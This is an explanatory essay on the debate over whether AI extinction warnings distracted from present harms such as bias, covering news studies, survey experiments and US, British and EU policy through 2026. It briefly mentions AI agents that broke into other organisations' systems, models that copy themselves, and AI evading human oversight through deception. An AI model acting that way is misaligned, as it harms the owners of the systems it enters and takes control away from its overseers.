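Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. Software then labelled the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as somebody giving a warning or something being at risk.

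The average number of articles rose from 132 a month before the release to 842 after it. The share that mentioned danger in some form rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, or from about 50 articles a month to about 380. Language about warnings became about three times as common.

Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 of the sentences that mentioned danger, half from each period. They counted how often AI was the source of the danger, and how often the danger was very broad or left unspecified, as in a general reference to "AI risks":

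| Share of the danger sentences | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the source of danger, first reader | 35% | 64% |
| AI is the source of danger, second reader | 31% | 67.5% |
| The threat is broad or unspecified, first reader | 13% | 28% |
| The threat is broad or unspecified, second reader | 16% | 30.5% |

Vague threats roughly doubled, which fits the idea that the press had become more interested in catastrophe. But specific threats, measured by subtracting the vague ones from all sentences in which AI was the danger, also rose, from 22 to 36 percent by the first reader's count and from 15 to 37 percent by the second's. These included fraud, abuse, cheating in exams and chatbots' effects on mental health.

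This study covers only the beginning of the quarrel, because its last articles date from 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement. It also does not count bias or surveillance separately, so those subjects could have lost coverage to fraud and cheating.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, cover a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 English-language news articles that reported some harm or risk from AI, published by outlets in 27 countries. The model then sorted the harms into categories. An article could appear in several:

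| Type of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks | 50.6% |
| – of which economic risks | 25.3% |
| – of which deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| – of which privacy | 13.6% |
| – of which discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Cognitive risks, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
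| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

By this count, about 2,100 articles mentioned discrimination and 1,200 mentioned an existential risk. The existential category was also broad, and included war and the use of nuclear weapons after people lost control of AI. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent compared with 6.8 percent).

These numbers are evidence against the idea that extinction took over the news, but they have weaknesses. The language model made many mistakes, including putting about 15 percent of the 1,060 harms that the researchers checked by hand in a plainly wrong category. Most of the articles the researchers tried to download were unavailable, often because of paywalls, so the sample may miss much of what officials and donors read.

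The results also depend on the choice of categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that about 21 percent of articles in both left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets covered misinformation. It found little coverage of privacy and security or of the safety and failures of AI systems, whereas Allaham and colleagues found privacy covered in more than one article in eight.

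The bigger problem is that Allaham and colleagues report one total for nearly three years. The share of articles mentioning discrimination could have fallen from 20 percent in 2022 to 12 percent in 2024, and the total would barely reflect the drop because most of the coverage came later. Their count shows that extinction did not dominate the news, but not whether it reduced coverage of anything else.

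### What does the distraction hypothesis claim?

According to the distraction hypothesis, attention to existential risk reduces attention or resources for present harms. Richards and colleagues, four AI researchers including a Google vice-president, explain how this could happen. People and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a dramatic subject can quickly draw everyone's attention. Governments also pass a limited number of laws each year, academics have limited time, and money spent on one problem can't be spent on another.

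They add that rules designed for a future superintelligence might work badly today. Restricting the publication of AI models, for example, could make it harder for a dangerous system to spread, but also harder for outsiders to inspect models or compete with large companies. They object to making existential risk a global priority, though not to research on it. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but on which society spends relatively little.

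Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising existential risk may hinder efforts to deal with known harms, but that prioritising known harms doesn't hinder efforts to deal with existential risk. This is the weakest part of their case, because if attention is finite, time spent on bias also leaves less for extinction. They could answer that work on present harms reduces long-term dangers as well, but they also accept that some research on existential risk, such as detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, brings immediate benefits.

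The two agendas don't necessarily compete just because public attention is finite. Interest in extinction might instead displace interest in unrelated topics, such as football or tax policy. It might even increase attention to present harms, if someone who reads about Hinton's fears becomes curious about AI and goes on to read about facial recognition.

Suppose a newspaper publishes 10 articles about AI a month, 4 of them on present harms. A year later it publishes 60 a month, including 12 on present harms and 15 on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 40 to 20 percent, but the number has tripled. Neither figure shows whether the warnings were a distraction, because that depends on how many articles on present harms the newspaper would have published if ChatGPT had appeared and nobody had warned of extinction. If it would have published 20, the warnings reduced coverage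 of present harms by 8 articles a month, and if it would have published 6, they increased it by 6.

If the hypothesis is true, we should be able to observe at least some of the following:

- People who hear warnings of extinction care less about present harms than similar people who don't hear them.
- When extinction is in the news, searches for present harms and for the people who campaign about them are lower than they would otherwise have been.
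- Editors, officials and donors turn down work on present harms that they would otherwise have accepted.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first prediction with three online experiments. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people in total, none of whom could take part twice. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants in February 2024. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

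In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductory texts about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

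Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: whether AI was capable of causing the outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table compares the group that read about existential risk with the control group. A positive number means the headlines raised the rating.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
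|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
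| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four would have passed that threshold by luck if no headline had any effect. The adjusted P values allow for this.

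People who read headlines about existential risk thought AI more capable of causing it, as intended. Their ratings of immediate harm also rose in six of seven results, whereas distraction should have lowered them. Only one of those six increases was statistically significant after adjustment.

In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger third experiment, ratings on the same question rose slightly. The simple average of the two effects is about −0.16 points, so a slight distracting effect on this one measure remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

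In the third experiment, all four groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing the immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Extinction would be worse than any amount of misinformation, but a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to show the difference.

A separate survey experiment with students had a similar result. Students prompted to think about AI safety expressed more support for solving AI ethics problems, and those who worried about one tended to worry about the other.

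Neither experiment could recreate the conditions of 2022, before a year of news about extinction. By February 2024, even the control group had probably seen many such headlines, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of reading five more. They also measured it immediately, and opinions may change differently over months of repetition.

### Searches and followers

The second prediction concerns what people look up. In late 2023 an AI governance analyst who placed himself closer to the safety side examined Google searches since January 2022. He chose 14 topics connected with present harms: five AI ethics researchers, five organisations and four subjects, such as algorithmic bias. People searched for most of these topics more after the warnings of spring 2023 than between ChatGPT's release and those warnings.

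That comparison can't rule out distraction, because ChatGPT was making everything about AI more popular. So the analyst used a simple causal model, in which searches for a topic depend on three things:

searches for the topic = b × interest in existential risk + c × interest in AI generally + everything else

The number b is the effect of interest in existential risk once general interest in AI is held constant. He measured it in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each series normally varies. An effect of 0.3 is fairly weak, and would move a topic from an average week to one busier than about 62 percent of weeks. Four of the 14 estimates had a 95 percent interval that excluded zero:

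| Topic | Estimated effect (b) | 95% interval | Change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| "AI ethics" | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

Two effects are positive and two are negative, so there is no clear pattern. The analyst found no distraction and named only copyright as a possible exception, but his figures suggest a second, small one for the term "AI ethics". Searches for both rose strongly after the spring. If the model is right, they would have risen even more without the interest in extinction, which is the kind of loss the distraction hypothesis describes.

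The model is probably wrong, as the analyst acknowledged, because it assumes that nothing in "everything else" affects both interest in extinction and interest in the topic. A lawsuit against an AI company could lead people to look up copyright in a week when extinction was out of the news, and in the model this coincidence would look like distraction. People also look up copyright for reasons unrelated to AI, such as music and films.

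The positive results have a similar problem. Bender was one of the best-known critics of the pause letter, so reporters writing about extinction had a reason to mention her. In the model, interest in existential risk has a larger effect on searches for Bender (0.4) than on searches for Yudkowsky (0.1), which suggests that the model partly measured interest in the quarrel itself. Someone who looks up Bender after reading about the letter may learn about exploited workers, or may learn only that she dismissed the letter.

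The analyst also counted Twitter followers. People who campaigned on present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan each had a sudden jump in followers around the time of the warnings. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that people would stop listening to them, though again the quarrel may have attracted the followers.

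### What about editors, officials and donors?

The distraction hypothesis is mainly about people who must choose between dangers, such as an editor with room for one AI story on the front page. The experiments didn't put participants in an editor's position, and when rating the dangers separately, they could give every one a score of 9. In their first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their main results use only the separate ratings.

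Influence can also build up slowly. A reporter who joined a newspaper in 2023 may make a career of covering superintelligence, and a foundation may take a year to change its strategy. A test lasting a few minutes, or even a few months of search data, would miss both.

Researchers could test this better by counting weekly stories on bias and surveillance in the same outlets, and checking whether coverage dropped after 30 May 2023 in those that gave the extinction statement the most space. They could also ask foundations for the grant applications rejected before and after that date. A drop in coverage could still have another cause, because outlets that covered the statement heavily may have differed from the rest in other ways.

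The evidence on funders and governments is mixed but doesn't suggest that their interest in present harms collapsed. The Ford and MacArthur foundations continued to fund AI ethics organisations in 2023, and the American executive order on AI that autumn covered bias and privacy. The summit at Bletchley Park, however, focused more on catastrophic risks.

Environmental politics offers an imperfect comparison. Air pollution contributes to about 10 percent of deaths worldwide, but over the past three decades its share of deaths has fallen in high-income and middle-income countries, though not in the poorest. Concern about climate change, a slower and less certain danger, may have taken attention away from air pollution, and the share might have fallen faster without that concern. Still, the decline shows that a society can make progress on a near danger while worrying about a more distant one.

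Even a proven trade-off wouldn't settle who was right, because how much lost attention is acceptable depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

### Which warnings move the public?

By 2025 some people who feared extinction had concluded that talking about it was a poor way to win support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

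Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last overall. The low score on mental health was largely due to one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. No single message explains the low score on existential risk, which was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups.

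The researchers are campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously, so a different result would have suited their cause better. They suggest three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to something they have never experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them, because it only measured which messages people preferred.

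The method also measures only relative appeal, so a message people care about can still finish last if they care about other things more. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so many of those who preferred the messages about jobs may have feared extinction too.

In June 2025 they also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. About 60 percent worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs, but people ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the 2023 letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

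This study did not test for distraction, but it makes a large effect on the public less likely, because few people found the warnings compelling and few looked them up. The results are also uncomfortable for AI ethics, because the present harms that most concerned the public were not necessarily the ones its researchers had spent years documenting. None of the six themes was racial bias or surveillance, and inequality, the closest to the community's traditional concerns, did poorly.

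### How did the press map the factions in September 2026?

The risk of extinction was back in the news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Companies had also recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The 2025 surveys predate these events, so the public may now find the risk less remote.

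In 2023 the press often described a contest between two sides, but Texas Public Radio's guide to the debate, written by Katie McQue for NPR, treats AI ethics as one of several factions. McQue names Gebru as a leading voice and repeats the argument that existential threats can distract from immediate harms. She lists autonomous weapons among the community's concerns, along with usual ones such as bias and surveillance.

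The guide divides people in AI safety into "safetyists," who do the research and call for regulation, and effective altruists, who mostly provide the money. This division is too simple, since it counts Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, as an effective altruist.

Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes "doomers", accelerationists and a cautious middle made up largely of big technology companies. These groups differ in how fast they want AI to develop and how much they fear it. Someone whose main worry is a biased hiring model fits none of them. If many reporters sort the debate this way, AI ethics researchers could lose attention even when readers still care about the harms they study.

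Meanwhile, other people had taken up some of those harms. The populist right, represented in the NPR guide by Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson, campaigned on lost jobs, child safety and the power of technology companies. Jobs and children were the two themes that had done best in the message tests a year earlier. Bannon appeared with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders at a conference in Washington that month to call for significant restrictions on AI. Sanders also wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, so at least one prominent politician was campaigning on both present harms and loss of control.

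## Which community did governments listen to?

Governments listened to both communities, but they differed in which one they listened to first and which they gave more weight. American officials took up the AI ethics agenda first and then added AI safety. The British government held a summit and founded an institute, both focused mainly on catastrophic risk. The European Union's law first focused on discrimination and other rights violations, and requirements for the most powerful models were added late in drafting.

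### Three American texts in thirteen months

The White House's science office published its first major statement on AI and rights on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* sets out five protections that people should have when an automated system affects them:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should consult the people affected, test the system before using it, and be prepared not to use it at all.
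- **No algorithmic discrimination.** They should check whether results differ between groups, and publish what they find where possible.
- **Data privacy.** People should control how others use their data, and nobody should monitor them continuously at work, at school or at home.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know that a system is in use and why it reached its decision.
- **A human alternative.** They should be able to opt out where appropriate, and appeal to a person.

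The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services, however simple the technology. COMPAS and the hiring model from the earlier example would both qualify. Almost everything in the Blueprint comes from the AI ethics agenda. None of its five protections deals with a system that escapes its operators' control, though a safety researcher would welcome the option it includes of not using a dangerous system.

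The document also had no legal force. The HR Policy Association (2022) pointed its members to the statement that it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and noted that the White House had originally called for something stronger.

The subject had changed by 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. In the first, the companies agreed to red-team their models and to give significant attention to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; models that copy themselves; and societal risks such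 as bias and discrimination.

Four of those five subjects fit the AI safety agenda better than the ethics one. But bias comes up again in the sixth commitment, on public reporting, and the seventh, on research, so the companies did not simply replace one agenda with the other. The bigger change was in scope, because where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then available. If a bank had signed the commitments, it could still have used a biased credit model without breaking them.

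President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It is much longer than either of the earlier texts and gives each community much of what it wanted. Its eight principles include security against biological and cyber threats, support for workers, privacy, and civil rights. The civil rights principle cites the Blueprint and refers to discrimination "from hiring to housing to healthcare".

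The safety part of the order depends on its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding weaknesses for cyberattacks, and "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third is close to what Bostrom warned about in 2014.

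Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of their red teaming. Until officials wrote a better rule, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in about eleven and a half days.

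Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the reporting threshold, so Biden was mostly regulating models that nobody had released. Critics of existential risk had predicted this. But the rule only required reporting, which would have been little use if it began after a dangerous model was finished.

The civil rights section covers present harms in more detail. Among other things, Biden told:

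- the Attorney General to report within a year on AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, bail, risk scores and predictive policing
- the Department of Labor to publish guidance within a year on discrimination by hiring systems, for companies with federal contracts
- the health department to plan for the use of algorithms in public benefits, including ways to detect unjust refusals and appeal to a human reviewer
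- the housing department to issue guidance within 180 days on software that screens tenants

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave more pages to AI ethics concerns and assigned work on them to more government departments, but its main new duty on developers addressed AI safety. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to make companies report to the government. On discrimination, he could in several places only "encourage" independent regulators to consider using their powers.

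That difference doesn't prove that he cared more about catastrophe. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal, so officials mainly needed to explain and enforce the law, but no law required a company to tell the government that its model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The order also required federal agencies to follow minimum practices when their own use of AI affected people's rights. Several of those practices came from the Blueprint, so some of its advice was becoming binding for the government's own systems.

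The order did not leave out ethics researchers, and some were pleased with it. Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Critics thought it would be hard to enforce or included too little about the data used to build AI systems, but they generally didn't complain that it ignored present harms.

### Who was in the room at the Senate?

Between September and December 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators hosted nine closed consultations called AI Insight Forums. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records who attended and what they said afterwards.

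The first forum, on 13 September, was the best attended by senators and the least balanced of the early ones. More than 65 senators heard 22 guests but could not ask questions. About 60 percent of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies, including Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* lists Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the paper on the Uber and Tesla crashes, among the outsiders. CDIA's *Topics and Issues* also lists Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's ethics team, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

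People from both communities also attended later forums. The table lists some of the guests most clearly associated with each, though the sorting is approximate.

| Forum | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening session | Deborah Raji, Rumman Chowdhury | Jack Clark |
| 2. Innovation | Alondra Nelson, Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Max Tegmark |
| 4. High-impact uses | Margaret Mitchell, Arvind Narayanan, Cathy O'Neil, Julia Stoyanovich, Surya Mattu | None |
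| 6. Privacy and liability | Mutale Nkonde | Mackenzie Arnold |
| 8. "Doomsday scenarios" | Janet Haven, Renée Cummings | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Malo Bourgon, Jared Kaplan, Aleksander Mądry |

By this count, the Senate heard from more people in AI ethics than in AI safety. Only one of the nine forums was about catastrophe. Fortune (2023) summarised the others as covering subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security.

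Ethics researchers were invited to the fourth forum. Narayanan told senators there that some products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, may not work for anyone, which is a different problem from working badly for some groups. Mattu, one of the journalists behind ProPublica's COMPAS investigation, wanted to talk about consent. But they shared two hours with 14 others, including the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, who reportedly got a notable amount of the time. Mitchell replied "EVERYTHING" when asked which other subjects she would have liked to discuss.

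Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking all 17 guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that advanced AI ends in disaster. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a double-digit figure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide. He also noticed that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

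Russell's remark fits the guest list, which included investors and company executives as well as academics, and suggests that the AI safety researchers there were arguing mainly with the industry. Okezue Bell, who runs the youth organisation Fidutam, described another argument, about whether artificial general intelligence should be the main disaster to worry about. He thought discrimination and disinformation could also grow into large-scale dangers.

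More guests came from companies than from either community. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The civil society guests included trade unions and conservative think tanks, so AI ethics researchers were only a small part of that group. The last forum, on national security, was the most lopsided, with two civil liberties groups and one union among many technology and defence companies. In his short opening speech there, Schumer referred to China, its government or its investors eight times.

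Being invited also had little effect on policy. Schumer promised legislation within months, but Congress passed no broad AI law. In May 2024 he and his colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in public spending on non-defence AI research. It mostly left present harms and catastrophic risks to committees for further consideration.

### How did Britain come to concentrate on catastrophe?

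In March 2023 the British government published a white paper that was much closer to the Blueprint than to a response to the threat of extinction. The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and people's right to contest a decision, but gave them no new legal powers.

A month later the government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a Foundation Model Taskforce. That was more than the $76 million that the two largest philanthropic funders gave AI safety in 2023, though the taskforce didn't have to spend it all in one year. In May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office said they had discussed "existential threats". Price notes that the subject also came up at the White House and in a speech by the president of the European Commission.

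Sunak made the taskforce's direction clearer by appointing Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. Hogarth had published an essay that April warning against a race to build "God-like AI". Yoshua Bengio joined the advisory board, and the first outside partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction. In September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

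The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day the delegates discussed risks in four groups:

- misuse of advanced AI that could threaten global safety
- sudden and unpredictable advances in what AI can do
- loss of control over AI
- the effects of AI on society, including democracy, human rights, fairness and equality

The first three concerned catastrophic risks, and the fourth had to cover nearly the whole AI ethics agenda.

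Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated it. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI, such as people fired by an algorithm or judged by a lender on their identity or postcode. They wanted these people to have a say in the rules.

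The government had already said that it kept the focus narrow because it thought existing international and domestic processes could best deal with misinformation, bias and the loss of jobs. It said it did not mean to minimise these issues.

This is a reasonable argument about summits, because a dangerous model built in one country can harm people in all the others, while a British regulator can investigate a British employer without involving other governments. But it holds only if someone is dealing with the other problems at home. Britain's regulators had received principles but no new powers, and the government had a bill before Parliament that would loosen the limits on fully automated decisions. This gave the signatories good reason to doubt that their concerns would be properly addressed.

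Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a similar objection in a speech in London on the first day of the summit. She asked whether it was not existential for an older man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Her examples used "existential" far more broadly than its technical meaning, but they presented the ethics community's case to the summit's attendees. Ten foundations announced their $200 million pledge on the same day.

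The declaration was broader than the agenda. Governments from 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a text that mentioned human rights, fairness, privacy and bias. Its strongest language was about the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. AI ethics organisations had some presence, as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute both attended.

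The more lasting decision was to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute's plans for testing models covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as biased outputs and discrimination, which it classed as societal impacts. Of the three governments, Britain most clearly favoured the AI safety community, backing it with money and staff as well as words. But Britain did not pass a law, so companies gave the institute access to their models voluntarily.

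### Europe started with uses and added models

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. The proposal regulated AI by its use, banning a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. A company selling a hiring model would have to check its training data, keep records and arrange for human oversight. These rules reflected concerns similar to those raised in *Gender Shades*.

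The proposal did not specifically address general-purpose models, which can write an essay, sort job applications or produce computer code. As a result, a recruitment firm that built its product on such a model would carry the legal duties, even if the fault lay in the model and only its original developer could inspect it.

People from both communities wanted to close the gap. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for this from 2021, and in April 2023 AI ethics researchers including Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna signed a policy brief that called for the same change. People in both communities supported the same policy for different reasons, much as Stix and Maas had recommended.

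The strongest opposition to binding rules came from governments that wanted to protect their own AI companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a compromise in December that requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, follow copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

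The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. The Act's explanatory text lists dangers that would concern one community or the other: weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and threats to privacy.

The rights-based rules grew during the negotiations too, alongside the new duties. Parliament and the member states added a ban on most systems that read emotions at work or school, and a duty on some users of high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights. European lawmakers had to bargain over powerful models and discrimination in a single text, so this was an obvious place to see whether concern about the first was driving out concern about the second. They strengthened the rules on both, though nobody can know what they would have done about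 discrimination if ChatGPT had never appeared.

The effect of the different approaches is easiest to see by comparing the hiring model with a new frontier model.

| Text | Company using a biased hiring model | Developer of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, October 2022 | Advice to test for discrimination, explain decisions and offer human review | The same advice, if the model affects people's rights |
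| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Nothing | A promise to test for weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and bias |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Guidance, if it had federal contracts | A duty to report training, security and test results |
| British policy, November 2023 | Principles applied by existing regulators | Voluntary testing by the AI Safety Institute |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | Legal duties for a high-risk use | Legal duties to assess and reduce systemic risks |

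### Fellows, think tanks and officials

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He argued that the network was pushing fears of an AI apocalypse to the top of Washington's agenda, and that this might crowd out other worries and benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network.

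Many of these fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in government. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was separate. Its founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, and remained so until they could set up their own organisation and pay the fellows directly. He also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows, according to The New American, a right-wing magazine hostile to the network.

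Levine's reply answers the charge that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows orders, but a donor doesn't need to choose each fellow if it can choose which fellowship to fund. But a fellow may disagree with whoever pays her salary, and outside bodies have long paid for experts to work in Congress, as the American Association for the Advancement of Science has since 1973. To show that the fellows changed policy, somebody would have to compare their offices' proposals with those of similar offices that had no such fellows.

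In 2023 members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on privacy technology, workers' rights, deepfakes, deceptive election material and the labelling of AI content, which suggests that Congress was not preoccupied with existential risk. An idea associated with AI safety also gained some ground. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring licences for developers of advanced general-purpose models, as well as for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Raji objected that only a few companies could comply, so licensing would entrench existing monopolies. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

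The fellowships were part of a larger effort. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that several well-funded AI policy think tanks had opened in Washington within a few months, most of them linked to effective altruism. Some wanted to limit the development of advanced models.

In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy said that its grantees had contributed to the British summit, the American executive order and a meeting on AI risk between Chinese and American scientists. It described its part in the year's developments across all its causes as "sometimes modest", and didn't say which parts of the order or the summit its grantees had influenced. A donor has some reason to exaggerate its success, but after Politico's report Open Philanthropy also had a reason to play down its influence in Washington, so its claim deserves some weight.

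People from AI ethics also joined the government, in more senior posts than people from AI safety. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, was acting director of the White House science office and led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic fairness, helped to write it while serving as a White House adviser. In November 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, hired Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West from the AI Now Institute as advisers.

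These appointments were public, and the officials answered to an elected president or to a commission created by Congress, so the appointments are easier to defend than fellowships paid for by a donor. But they are at least as strong evidence of influence, because the Blueprint closely matches the published views of the people who wrote it, while nobody has traced any clause of the executive order to one of the fellows Bordelon described.

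Britain is the strongest example of the AI safety community influencing a government. The government put Hogarth, who feared "God-like AI", in charge of its taskforce, brought in organisations that shared his concerns, and held a summit largely about those concerns. But the direction of influence is uncertain. Sunak may already have been worried when he chose Hogarth, or he may have wanted Britain to lead on a subject that no other government had claimed.

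### What was left by 2026?

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a legal note published by CounselStack. This removed the basis for both the reporting duty and the instructions on civil rights. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order (Federal Register, 2025). Neither community had got its part of the order passed as a law, which a new president could not have revoked alone.

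Government work on security risks recovered better. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and kept it testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration also called for such testing, but told officials to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on managing AI risks.

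Britain's Labour government had made a similar change that February, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been a small part of the institute's original plans.

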